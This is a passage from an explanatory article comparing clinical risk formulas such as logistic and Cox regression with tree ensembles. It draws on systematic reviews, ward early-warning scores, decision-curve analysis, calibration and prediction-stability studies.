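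At the bedside, an additive model's sorted list of terms looks much like a list of SHAP values. The additive model is still more useful to an auditor, because each curve applies to every patient. Anyone who finds a suspicious curve can tell exactly which patients it affects and change the curve.

The detail in the curves can also mislead. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 67 and 86, and dips above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump. They think the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but that it may also be an accident of the data, as the dip probably is. They recommend refitting the model on a different sample of patients to see whether the jump at 86 remains.

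## How much accuracy a formula gives up

Defenders of formulas and ensembles disagree about how often an ensemble predicts better from tabular data. The best-known answer is from Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), who found in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* that machine learning has no average advantage over logistic regression in fair comparisons. Later studies of ordinary clinical data have mostly had the same result. The clearest exception is predicting which hospital ward patients are about to get much worse.

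### The 2019 review

Christodoulou and colleagues searched the medical literature from January 2016 to August 2017 and kept 71 studies in which researchers had used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict the same outcome. Most of the studies were small, with medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor, where an event is a patient in the rarer outcome group. The most common machine-learning methods were single decision trees (30 studies), random forests (28), neural networks (26) and support vector machines (24), which find the boundary that best separates two groups of patients.

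A comparison can be unfair if one method gets help that the other doesn't. The reviewers therefore checked each comparison for five problems:

- an unsound or unclear test of the models
- letting the data choose the variables for one method but not the other
- giving the two methods continuous variables, such as age, in different forms
- giving the two methods different predictors
- correcting for a rare outcome in only one of the methods.

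A comparison had a low risk of bias only if it had none of the five. Of the 282 comparisons with usable AUROCs, 145 met this standard and 137 did not.

The reviewers averaged the differences on a log-odds scale, because the AUROC can't go above 1 and a gain of 0.02 is harder to achieve at 0.95 than at 0.70. The conversion is

logit(AUROC) = ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC))

In the 145 fairer comparisons, the average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47).

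If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.75, its logit is 1.10, and adding 0.34 gives 1.44, or an AUROC of 0.81. The estimated gain from machine learning is therefore about 0.06 in the biased comparisons and zero in the fairer ones. In the fairer comparisons, the interval for machine learning's AUROC runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, so an average difference of about 0.03 in either direction is still possible.

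Poor testing was the most common problem. In 48 of the 71 studies, the test of at least one model was unclear or possibly biased, often because the researchers had used all the patients, including those in the test, to tune the model's settings or choose its variables. Such mistakes tend to favour flexible methods, which overfit more easily.

The review's title is stronger than its result. The average difference could be zero because machine learning did better on some problems and worse on others, and the reviewers didn't investigate what might explain such variation. The result also covers only how well models rank patients by risk, since most of the studies didn't assess calibration and only one measured clinical usefulness.

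Many of these studies didn't build the best version of either kind of model. For the most common algorithms, at least half of the studies didn't clearly explain how they chose the settings, so some of the ensembles may have had poor ones. Gradient boosting, the method behind eCARTv5, was not among the four most common methods. Single trees were, and they did worse than every other kind of machine learning. The regressions were also often crude. Only seven studies checked whether a variable needed a curve, and 63 didn't mention interactions.

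The review also provides little evidence on large sets of predictors, where people expect machine learning to do best. Only seven studies used more than 100 predictors, and their 23 comparisons were all at high risk of bias. The median difference in AUROC across those comparisons was just 0.005.

### Comparisons since 2019

Hu and colleagues concluded in a 2025 viewpoint article, based on selected studies, that no method is best for all tabular clinical data. Other researchers have run new comparisons, most of which showed small gaps in accuracy.

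Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, compared Cox regression with random forests and a neural network, all of which predict the time until an event. They used nested cross-validation, choosing each model's settings in an inner round of tests and measuring its accuracy in an outer round on patients not used to choose those settings. This avoids the most common flaw in the studies covered by the 2019 review, but it doesn't show how a model would perform at another hospital.

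They also combined the Cox model's predictions with those of a forest or neural network. If the combination predicts no better than the Cox model alone, the more complex model adds no useful information to the formula's predictions.

In simulated data with nonlinear effects or interactions, machine learning did better than Cox regression once there were at least 500 patients. It also did better on medical images and on clinical data with very many variables, but its gains on ordinary tabular clinical data were minimal. In some cases, a Cox model with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, recovered much of the advantage. Since the flexible methods could detect nonlinear effects and interactions in a few hundred simulated patients, their small gains on real tabular data suggest that such data often contain few strong effects of either kind.

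Research on particular diseases has found similar results, though the evidence is weaker. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). These averages come from different studies of different patients, so they can't show which method is better. The wide range for machine learning is more informative, because most of those models were trained on fairly small data sets, where an impressive score is often a sign of overfitting. In two studies that the review singles out, machine learning did slightly better than regression.

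*Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* is a meta-analysis of studies that predict outcomes for patients whose narrowed heart arteries have been widened, usually with a stent. Machine learning predicted major bleeding and a combined measure of serious heart problems marginally better than traditional risk scores did. But every study had a high risk of bias, and only one algorithm had been externally validated. In the 2019 review, biased comparisons showed a gap of about 0.06 and fair ones showed none, so a marginal lead in studies like these is not good evidence of a real advantage.

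*Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* reports that, among adults taking medication for HIV, logistic regression was best at distinguishing those with metabolic syndrome from those without it. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of problems, such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar, that raises the risk of heart disease. A random forest and a method that compares each patient with the most similar past patients did almost as well.

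### A very large test on British records

*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (Aslam, Chapman and colleagues, August 2026) used general-practice records of people aged 65 or over in the UK to predict who would have an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. It used 570,125 patients for training and 63,347 for testing, and about a fifth were admitted. Small samples might explain why ensembles gain so little, and this study is large enough to test that. The 1,011 predictors were 190 medical conditions, 802 kinds of prescription and 19 facts about the person, such as age and the deprivation of the area.

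The researchers compared a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, a random forest of 500 trees and a neural network that also used the order and timing of events. They first ran five-fold cross-validation on the training patients, testing on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. They then tested the final models on the patients they had set aside.

| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC in the held-out patients |
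|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with lasso | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| Neural network | 0.712 | 0.702 |

The forest's AUROC was 0.029 higher in the first test and 0.023 lower in the second. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the held-out group had more than 12,000 admissions, enough to estimate an AUROC to within about 0.005.

A more likely cause is that the team gave extra weight to admission, the rarer outcome, when training the final models, but not when training the regression and the forest in cross-validation. So neither the regression's better held-out result nor the forest's better cross-validation result shows that one method is better in general. With more than half a million patients, the way the models were trained mattered about as much as the choice between a formula and an ensemble.

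In 42% of general practices, the final forest's AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. This also suggests that something was wrong with the forest. Aslam and colleagues point out that these practices had only about 40 patients each in the test and few admissions. Small numbers make the AUROC unstable, but a model with an overall AUROC of 0.71 should fall below 0.5 in far fewer practices.

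The researchers recommend the regression partly for its calibration, but the results don't quite support their description of it as the only one of the three models that needs no correction. All three overestimated risk before correction, which tends to happen when the rarer outcome is given extra weight. Christodoulou and colleagues had warned against rebalancing clinical data for this reason. After correction, the regression had a calibration slope of 0.82 and the forest 0.76, where 1 is ideal, so both still gave predictions that were too extreme.

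The regression kept 548 coefficients. It is still a formula, and an auditor could look up the effect of any one prescription, but nobody could calculate a patient's risk with it by hand. The study also drew all its patients from one database.

### Tabular foundation models

Formulas have had an advantage in small data sets, but a new kind of neural network, the tabular foundation model, may reduce it. Developers train the model on many tables so that it learns general patterns in how columns relate to outcomes. With TabPFN, one of the best-known examples, a hospital supplies the records and outcomes of its past patients along with a new patient's record, and the model returns a prediction without further training.

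*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which the second version of TabPFN beat all previous methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Many clinical data sets have fewer than 10,000 patients, so the result could matter a great deal for hospitals. The third version can use up to a million training rows.

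The *Nature* result is about tables in general, and clinical data tend to be noisier than most. For healthcare, Lotfian Delouee and colleagues scored eight models on six qualities, including how much data each needs, how well it protects privacy and how easily a clinician can interpret it. They used two tasks, screening for iron deficiency and predicting heart failure, and the rankings changed with the priorities of each task. None of the eight was a risk formula, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a formula would lose. A hospital considering one of these models would need to run a well-made regression on the same patients to find out.

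### Early warning scores, the strongest case for ensembles

Tree ensembles outperform formulas most clearly at predicting deterioration on hospital wards. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six scores on the 362,926 hospital stays already mentioned, from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. In 16,693 of these stays (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting either event within the next 24 hours.

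| Score | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Boosted trees | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Points for vital signs | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Points for vital signs | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI score | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI score | 0.808 |
| MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) | Points for vital signs | 0.757 |

eCARTv5 was ahead of NEWS at all seven hospitals, by between 0.05 and 0.09. None of these hospitals had contributed data to its development. The practical difference was also large. When the researchers set eCARTv5 to catch about as many cases as a NEWS score of 5, it flagged 73,761 stays and NEWS flagged 115,301. Of the 16,693 deteriorations, eCARTv5 caught 13,989 and NEWS caught 14,055. It therefore missed 66 more cases than NEWS but raised alarms for 41,540 fewer patients.

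One reason for caution is that two of the researchers hold a patent on eCART, and one of them also has a stake in AgileMD, the company behind it. The researchers also calculated eCARTv5 and NEWS afterwards from stored records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores were live at the time. Staff who acted on a live score may have prevented some of the events it predicted, which would make that score look worse. This doesn't affect the comparison between eCARTv5 and NEWS. The AUROCs are higher than in many other studies because the researchers drew one random observation per stay, so the 0.895 isn't comparable with figures from studies that used every observation.

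### How much of the lead comes from the trees

The researchers acknowledge that eCARTv5 outperforms NEWS partly because its boosted trees handle interactions and missing values, and partly because it has dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, and none of the other scores uses either. A formula could include both as ordinary terms, so any accuracy they add is not a reason to prefer trees.

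*Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression* (2016), an earlier study by the eCART team, separated these effects more cleanly. It used records of 269,999 patients from five hospitals, building the models on the first 60% by date and testing them on the remaining 40%. The regressions and the machine-learning models all used personal details, laboratory results and vital signs. The outcome was cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death.

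| Model | AUROC | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.70 | |
| Logistic regression, straight lines | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression, curves | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.03 |

The first gain comes from using more measurements and weighting them according to the data. The second comes from letting risk rise at both ends of a scale, as it does for heart rate or temperature. A formula can do both, and only the last 0.03 of the total gain of 0.10 required the forest.

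If trees added the same 0.03 at Yale, they would account for a little under half of eCARTv5's 0.066 lead over NEWS, and the rest would come from extra data and curved terms. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different patients and eCARTv5 uses boosting instead of a random forest. Neither study fitted a regression with curved terms to eCARTv5's 97 variables, which would measure the trees' contribution directly.

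Comparing eCARTv5 with eCARTv2, its logistic regression predecessor, also doesn't isolate the effect of the model type. In past admissions, Churpek and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.775 for eCARTv2, which was barely ahead of NEWS. They say the improvement might be due to the boosted trees, the new variables that track trends or the more recent training data. The gap also varied widely by hospital system. It was 0.12 in one and 0.07 in another, while in the third eCARTv2 was slightly ahead.

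Missing data could explain only part of why eCARTv5 had no lead in the third system. That system had more missing data on trends in breathing rate, the measurement eCARTv5 relies on most. But in later admissions to the same system, even more of these data were missing and eCARTv5 was ahead by 0.04.

Other researchers have found that regression can capture much of the gain over points scores. A review by Linnen and colleagues, which *MultiCardioNet* summarises, covers six studies of statistical models for ward deterioration, and four of the six models were regressions. The models had a mean AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the points scores, and needed 4.9 alarms for each true case, compared with 7.1.

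### What makes the gap wide or narrow

An ensemble can beat a formula only by finding a pattern that the formula leaves out, and the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables form 190 pairs that might interact, which a team of doctors and statisticians could discuss one by one. The 97 variables in eCARTv5 form 4,656 pairs, and the 1,011 predictors in the British study form more than half a million.

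Most interactions have little effect on the AUROC, however. Suppose the patients on a ward fall into four equal groups according to whether they breathe fast and whether they need oxygen. The risk of deterioration is 2% with neither sign, 4% with either one alone and 20% with both, which is much higher than the separate effects of the two signs would suggest. Yet a formula without an interaction term, fitted to these patients, would give risks of about 1%, 5%, 5% and 19%. These are close to the true risks, and they put the groups in the right order, so the formula's AUROC is the same as an ensemble's.

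A formula without interaction terms loses AUROC when an interaction reverses the effect of a variable. Suppose the risk is 4% for patients with neither sign or both, and 12% for those with just one. Averaged over all patients, neither sign changes the risk, so the formula gives everyone a risk of 8% and has an AUROC of 0.5. A model with the interaction reaches 0.64. Reversals like this are probably uncommon among clinical measurements. Hu and colleagues describe typical clinical data as a small set of meaningful predictors with mostly straight-line effects and few complex interactions.

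A formula may give up more accuracy when it has to serve very different patients. Among women in hospital for childbirth, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.708 for the older formula, which also did worse than NEWS. This was the largest gap in any patient group that Churpek and colleagues examined. Pregnancy changes what counts as a normal heart rate or blood pressure, so a coefficient fitted to all ward patients could easily lead to wrong risk estimates for these women. A separate formula for them might have narrowed the gap.

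Repeated measurements also help ensembles, but mostly by adding more variables. A typical stay in the eCARTv5 validation had 46 observations, from which software can compute the highest value, the lowest value and the trend. A formula can use these variables too, but someone has to decide how to handle missing values. Boosted trees can learn directly from the fact that nobody ordered a test.

The timing of events in a patient's history does not always improve predictions much. The neural network in the British study used the order of every diagnosis and prescription. Its accuracy dropped when Aslam and colleagues shuffled that order, so the timing helped, but even with the correct order the network did worse than a regression that ignored timing. A list of an older person's current conditions and medicines probably contains most of the information useful for predicting their risk over the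 next year.

The gap in accuracy between a formula and a tree ensemble usually narrows with fewer predictors, because there are fewer combinations to find. *MultiCardioNet* describes an intensive-care study that used only four vital signs. The random forest, the logistic regression and two other methods all had AUROCs between 0.762 and 0.781, although a neural network reached 0.814. Removing predictors lowered the models' accuracy only modestly in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026), which predicted deaths in hospital among 10,000 emergency patients, 1,211 of whom died. The reduced models left out laboratory results and other details and used only the vital signs and simple bedside checks from the first hour.

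Noise limits how accurate any method can be. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a true risk of 5% and the other half 20%, and that chance decides which patients in each half have the outcome. A model that gave every patient's true risk would have an AUROC of only 0.67. If a formula scores 0.66, an ensemble can improve on it by at most 0.01. Christodoulou and colleagues, like Rudin, see noise as a possible reason why complex models often add little in clinical prediction.

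Allowing curves in the formula removes much of the remaining gap in accuracy. In the 2016 ward study, curves closed half of the gap between plain regression and the random forest. In the 2015 study of hospital readmission by Caruana and colleagues, they closed nearly all of the gap with boosted trees. Curves could help little in the British study because nearly all of its predictors were yes-or-no.

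### How many events each method needs

Flexible methods need more data because they have to learn the shape of every relationship, while a regression assumes it. The number of events matters most, since a data set with 100,000 patients and 50 deaths contains little information about who dies.

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, studied this by simulation. They started from three groups of real patients, 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with serious brain injuries and 3,181 with minor head injuries. They copied the records many times to make large artificial populations, and then compared logistic regression and single trees with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines at different sample sizes. Christodoulou and colleagues cite the work as evidence that machine learning needs more data than regression, against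 the common belief that it copes better with many predictors.

Hu and colleagues cite a more recent estimate by Silvey and Liu, who found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per candidate predictor as logistic regression. Suppose a regression needs ten events for each of its 20 predictors, or 200 events in total. If 10% of patients have the event, that requires 2,000 patients. A random forest that needs 20 times as many events would require 4,000 events and 40,000 patients.

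By this standard, most of the studies in the 2019 review were too small for a random forest to reach its full accuracy, with a median of eight events per predictor. The review therefore gives a fair idea of results in a typical clinical study but is a poor guide to what an ensemble can achieve with a health system's entire records. The training data for eCARTv5 included 32,320 transfers to intensive care, more than 300 for each of its variables. The British study had about 110 admissions per predictor.

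The number of patients needed also depends on how strong the patterns are. In the simulations by Shamsutdinova and colleagues, 500 patients were enough for machine learning to overtake Cox regression, because the researchers had built curved relationships or interactions into the data. A weak interaction in noisy records might take many thousands of patients to detect, and even then it may add very little to the AUROC.

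Formulas can also be unreliable when they are developed from too little data. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of logistic regression models for yes-or-no outcomes had fewer patients than the recommended minimum. With samples that small, developing the formula again on another set of similar patients can produce a noticeably different one.

### The size of the loss

For a typical clinical data set, with a few thousand patients and a couple of dozen predictors, a formula's loss of accuracy is estimated to be close to zero, give or take about 0.03. With hundreds of thousands of patients and frequent measurements, a regression restricted to straight lines may lose about 0.06, and one with curves about 0.03. A points score that a nurse can add up loses more on hospital wards, about 0.07 for NEWS. Part of that loss comes from using fewer measurements, and a longer formula could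 recover that part.

In the table, a negative loss means that the formula did better.

| Comparison | Size | AUROC, formula against alternative | Formula's loss | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues, 145 fairer comparisons | Median study: 1,250 patients, 19 predictors | Equal on average | 0.00, give or take 0.03 | Mostly the same data, split or resampled |
| Christodoulou and colleagues, 137 biased comparisons | As above | For example, 0.75 against 0.81 | About 0.06 | Often unsound or unclear |
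| Shamsutdinova and colleagues, tabular clinical data | Several data sets | Nearly equal | Minimal | Nested cross-validation |
| *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* | Mostly small studies | 0.83 against 0.81 | −0.02 | Separate studies, few external tests |
| Aslam and colleagues, cross-validation | 570,125 patients, 1,011 predictors | 0.705 against 0.734 | 0.03 | Five-fold cross-validation |
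| Aslam and colleagues, final models | 63,347 test patients, 1,011 predictors | 0.733 against 0.710 | −0.02 | Held-out patients, same database |
| *Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression*, straight lines | 269,999 patients | 0.74 against 0.80 | 0.06 | Later patients, same hospitals |
| *Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression*, curves | 269,999 patients | 0.77 against 0.80 | 0.03 | Later patients, same hospitals |
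| Churpek and colleagues, eCARTv2 against eCARTv5 | 1,769,461 admissions, 97 predictors in eCARTv5 | 0.775 against 0.834 | 0.06 | Other hospitals |
| *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, NEWS against eCARTv5 | 362,926 stays, 97 predictors in eCARTv5 | 0.829 against 0.895 | 0.07 | Other hospitals |

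## Whether a small gain in accuracy changes patients' care

A formula whose AUROC is 0.03 lower than an ensemble's may miss many patients whom the ensemble would catch, or hardly any. The AUROC can't show which, because it covers every possible cut-off, including ones no clinician would use, and depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, describe an extreme case in which a model predicts a risk of 50% for everyone who stays well and just over 50.2% for everyone who falls ill. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its predictions would be useless to a doctor. Li and colleagues also note that a pair of patients with risks of 1% and 1.5% may affect the AUROC about as much as a pair with risks of 10% and 20%, although doctors care more about telling the second pair apart.

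### Weighing true positives against false ones

Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure in 2006 that accounts for the harm of false alarms, and Hu and colleagues describe their method, decision curve analysis, as a common way to assess a model's clinical value. For n patients and a decision threshold t, it uses the number of true positives (TP), who cross the threshold and will have the event, and false positives (FP), who cross it and won't:

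net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor follows from the threshold. Suppose a doctor offers a drug to anyone with a risk of 10% or more. For a patient at exactly 10%, the doctor must think treating and not treating are equally good. Of ten such patients, one will have the event and nine won't, so the benefit of treating the one must equal the harm of treating the nine. Each unnecessary treatment therefore counts for one-ninth (0.1/0.9) as much as a necessary one. At a threshold of 2%, it counts for only 1/49 as much. Doctors and patients have different thresholds, so researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of them, which is called a decision curve.

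In an invented example, Hospital A has 10,000 patients, 800 of whom will have the event, and its doctors treat any patient whose predicted risk is 10% or more.

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 800 | 9,200 | −0.0222 |
| Formula | 560 | 2,340 | 0.0300 |
| Ensemble | 572 | 2,300 | 0.0316 |

The calculation for the formula is 0.0560 − 0.2340 × 1/9. Per 10,000 patients, the ensemble finds 12 more who will have the event and treats 40 fewer who won't. At nine to one, avoiding 40 unnecessary treatments is worth about four true positives, so the total gain is equivalent to about 16 more true positives with no change in false positives.

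The gain for patients is smaller than 16, because treatment doesn't prevent every event. If the drug prevents one event in four, the formula prevents 140 events at Hospital A and the ensemble prevents 143.

### Drift and recalibration

Suppose that Hospital B installs the same two models and also has 800 events among 10,000 patients. The formula does as well there as at Hospital A, but the ensemble overestimates risk, though its AUROC could be identical at both hospitals. More patients cross the 10% threshold, so the ensemble produces 640 true positives and 3,700 false positives. Its net benefit is 0.0229, compared with 0.0300 for the formula. The difference equals about 71 true positives per 10,000 patients, more than four times the ensemble's gain at Hospital A.

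This can happen to a formula too. The Pooled Cohort Equations, for example, overestimated Americans' heart risk about twofold. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* warns that the Framingham score's predictions may be unreliable in populations very different from the one its developers studied.

The 4C Mortality Score, which British researchers built early in the Covid-19 pandemic, shows how quickly the death rate that goes with a score can change. It adds up points for eight facts, such as age and breathing rate, to estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* reports that, among the 35,463 patients used to build the score, 66.2% of the highest-risk group died. Among the 22,361 who entered the study over the next few weeks, the figure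 was 61.5%. In *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients*, which covered 959 admissions in Ontario, it was 54.2%. A Canadian doctor who quoted the original British rate to a patient in the highest-risk group would have overstated the risk of death by about 12 percentage points. The score's AUROC in Ontario was 0.81 in the first wave of infections, 0.74 in the second and 0.76 in the third, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have become worse at ranking patients by risk.

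The British team also trained boosted trees for comparison. On the later patients, the trees had a slightly higher AUROC than the points score (0.779 against 0.767), but their predicted risks were less accurate. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. It was 0.171 for the points score and 0.197 for the trees. Predicting the average risk of 30.1% for every patient would have scored about 0.210, only slightly worse than the trees. The team had trained the trees to make as few yes-or-no errors as possible and tuned them for AUROC, and neither goal requires accurate risks.

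A hospital can recalibrate either kind of model by comparing past predictions with outcomes and fitting a correction, usually an intercept and a slope on the log-odds scale. If the ensemble at Hospital B overstated every patient's odds by 50%, the hospital could subtract 0.41 from each log-odds, which would turn a predicted risk of 14.3% into 10%. Leaving the predictions alone and raising the treatment threshold from 10% to 14.3% would lead to the same treatment decisions. Neither change alters the ranking, so a model that still ranks patients well regains its net benefit.

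In the British study of emergency admissions, Aslam and colleagues report that after recalibration the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.9 percentage points for the random forest and 1.3 for the regression. Poor calibration is therefore a weak reason to reject an ensemble, because a hospital can check and correct it before using the model. The hospital needs enough local patients to estimate the correction, and it has to repeat the check as care changes.

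### Decision curves for regressions and ensembles

Researchers who compared regressions and ensembles by net benefit have found everything from a clear loss to a large gain. Some examples:

- Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, built models from 5,909 women with ovarian tumours and tested them on 3,199 others, to decide whom to refer to a cancer centre.
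- *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, the study of adults taking HIV medication, includes decision curves for eight methods.
- *Development and external validation of a machine learning model* predicts which patients will need a permanent drain for fluid on the brain after a brain haemorrhage.
- Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, studied 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 1,146 of whom had one.

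The last column of the table shows each difference in net benefit as extra true positives per 1,000 patients, with no increase in false positives.

| Prediction | Threshold | Regression | Ensemble | Ensemble's gain per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, with the CA125 blood test | 10% | 0.33 | 0.34 (random forest) | About 6 |
| Ovarian cancer, without CA125 | 10% | 0.34 | 0.34 (random forest) | About 0 |
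| Metabolic syndrome | 10% | 0.161 | 0.163 (random forest) | 2 |
| Drain after brain haemorrhage | 30% | 0.150 | 0.182 (random forest) | 32 |
| Drain after brain haemorrhage | 30% | 0.150 | 0.100 (boosted trees) | −50 |
| Blood clot in the leg | 2% | 0.173 | 0.149 (random forest) | About −24 |

In the ovarian study, the regression, the forest and the boosted trees all had an AUROC of 0.92 when they included the blood test. Compared with referring everyone, the regression avoided a net 23 unnecessary referrals per 100 women and the forest avoided 28. Five fewer referrals per 100 would matter to a busy cancer centre. But without the blood test, the regression and the forest each avoided 24, so the forest's advantage is uncertain.

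The gain in the brain haemorrhage study is clinically large. With the forest, doctors could find 32 more patients per 1,000 who need a drain, without any more false alarms. But boosted trees did much worse than the regression on the same patients, so reporting only the forest would make ensembles in general look stronger than they are. These figures also come from cross-validation, not from patients elsewhere.

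The net benefits for leg clots follow from the sensitivity and specificity that Yusufujiang and colleagues published. The 2% threshold is low because an untreated clot can travel to the lungs and kill. At that threshold, the regression missed about 23 of the 1,146 clots and the forest about 218. The forest would have spared about 2,470 people without a clot an unnecessary scan, but the threshold treats one missed clot as equal to 49 unnecessary scans, so this benefit equals finding only about 50 clots. Scanning everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.172, better than the forest and about the same as the regression. The AUROCs were close, at 0.84 for the regression and 0.81 for the forest, even though the forest missed 195 more clots. The forest estimated risk as the share of its trees that voted for a clot, which can easily be zero for someone with a small but real risk. Recalibration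 might have helped.

Some published decision curves show an advantage for ensembles that recalibration could remove. *Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients* compares models that predict clots from a type of long-term drip. Three tree ensembles were useful at thresholds from about 1% to 50%, but above about 18%, using the regression was worse than treating nobody. Apart from chance, this can't happen with a well-calibrated model. The share of its flagged patients who have the event is at least as high as the threshold, so its net benefit can't be negative. The regression must have overestimated risk for the patients it flagged.

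Small differences between models can also result from rounding. *Development and internal temporal validation of an explainable XGBoost model* compares boosted trees with logistic regression for predicting pregnancy after the transfer of a frozen embryo. At a threshold of 30%, boosted trees gave 4 fewer true positives and 15 fewer false positives per 100 patients than treating everyone, while logistic regression gave 3 and 12 fewer. A false positive counts three-sevenths as much as a true positive at this threshold, so the net gains are equivalent to about 2.4 and 2.1 true positives per 100 patients. Rounding to whole patients could account for the difference.

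Regression did better in a much larger study, *Development and internal-external validation of statistical and machine learning models*, which predicted death from breast cancer within ten years among 141,765 women in England. The researchers built the models on women diagnosed from 2000 to 2009 and tested them region by region on women diagnosed later. A Cox regression had a C-index (the version of the AUROC for time-to-event data) of 0.858, compared with 0.821 for boosted trees. The regressions generally had higher net benefit, and the boosted trees did more harm than good at some thresholds for women with the earliest stage of cancer. The comparison somewhat favoured regression, because the trees had to use the predictors selected for one of the regression models.

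### One patient, several risks

Two models with the same AUROC can put the same person on different sides of a treatment threshold. To test this, Li and colleagues applied 19 techniques to the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England. The techniques included QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, and several random forests and neural networks. Nearly all used the same predictors, and all had an AUROC of about 0.87.

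The individual predictions differed widely. For patients whose ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke was about 10% according to QRISK3 (between 9.5% and 10.5%), the other models gave these ranges:

- 2.9% to 9.2% with a random forest
- 2.4% to 7.2% with a neural network
- 2.2% to 5.8% with a logistic regression.

Many of these patients would reach the British threshold of 10% for a statin with QRISK3, but the forest's whole range is below that threshold. QRISK3 places 223,815 patients above a threshold of 7.5%, and 57.8% of them would fall below it with another model.

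Much of the difference came from censoring, which here means that patients left their practice before the ten years were over. If 1,000 people each have about a 1% risk per year, their ten-year risk is about 10%. But if half of them move away after five years, the records will show about 50 events among those who stayed and 25 among those who left, or 7.5% overall. A model that counts everyone who left without an event as healthy for the full ten years will predict the lower figure. In the English records, only about one patient in eight had either an event or ten full years of follow-up. QRISK3, a Cox model, allowed for censoring, but the forest, the neural network and the logistic regression did not.

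This is therefore weaker evidence against ensembles than it first seems. The logistic regression is also a formula, and its predictions were the lowest of the three. Some ensembles handle censoring, though in 2020 Li and colleagues knew of no software that could run them on so many patients. The breast cancer study later adapted boosted trees to censored data. Li and colleagues still prefer models like QRISK3, which account for censoring and can be explained.

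Correcting for censoring would not make the models agree. When Li and colleagues left out the censored patients, the predictions shifted but varied just as much. Recalibration could raise the forest's average predicted risk to the right level, but it could not remove the spread. Among people with the same QRISK3 risk, the forest predicts three times as much risk for some as for others. These data do not show which model ranks a particular person correctly.

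Disagreements like these matter most near a threshold. One patient with a suspected leg clot had an estimated risk of 36% with logistic regression and 3% with the forest. Both are above the 2% threshold, so this patient would get a scan either way. Another patient's estimated risk was 1.1% with ordinary logistic regression and 2.8% with a version that shrinks the coefficients, so whether this patient got a scan would depend on which regression was used, even though both use the same six facts.

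### Refitting the same model

A single method can also give one person very different risks, depending on which patients its developers happened to have. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes each published model as one of many that other samples of the same size would have produced. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, propose a way to measure the problem:

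1. Build the model and record its prediction for every patient.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the same patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole process of building the model on the new sample, including any choice of variables and settings.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of the original patients.
5. Do this at least 200 times, and average the differences between the new predictions and the original ones.

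They tried this on the records of 40,830 heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. All the models in the table used the same seven predictors.

| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 0.3 percentage points |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 3 points |
| Logistic regression with lasso | 752 (53) | 1.9 points |
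| Random forest, default settings | 752 (53) | 4.7 points |
| Random forest, trees at most three questions deep | 752 (53) | 1.9 points |

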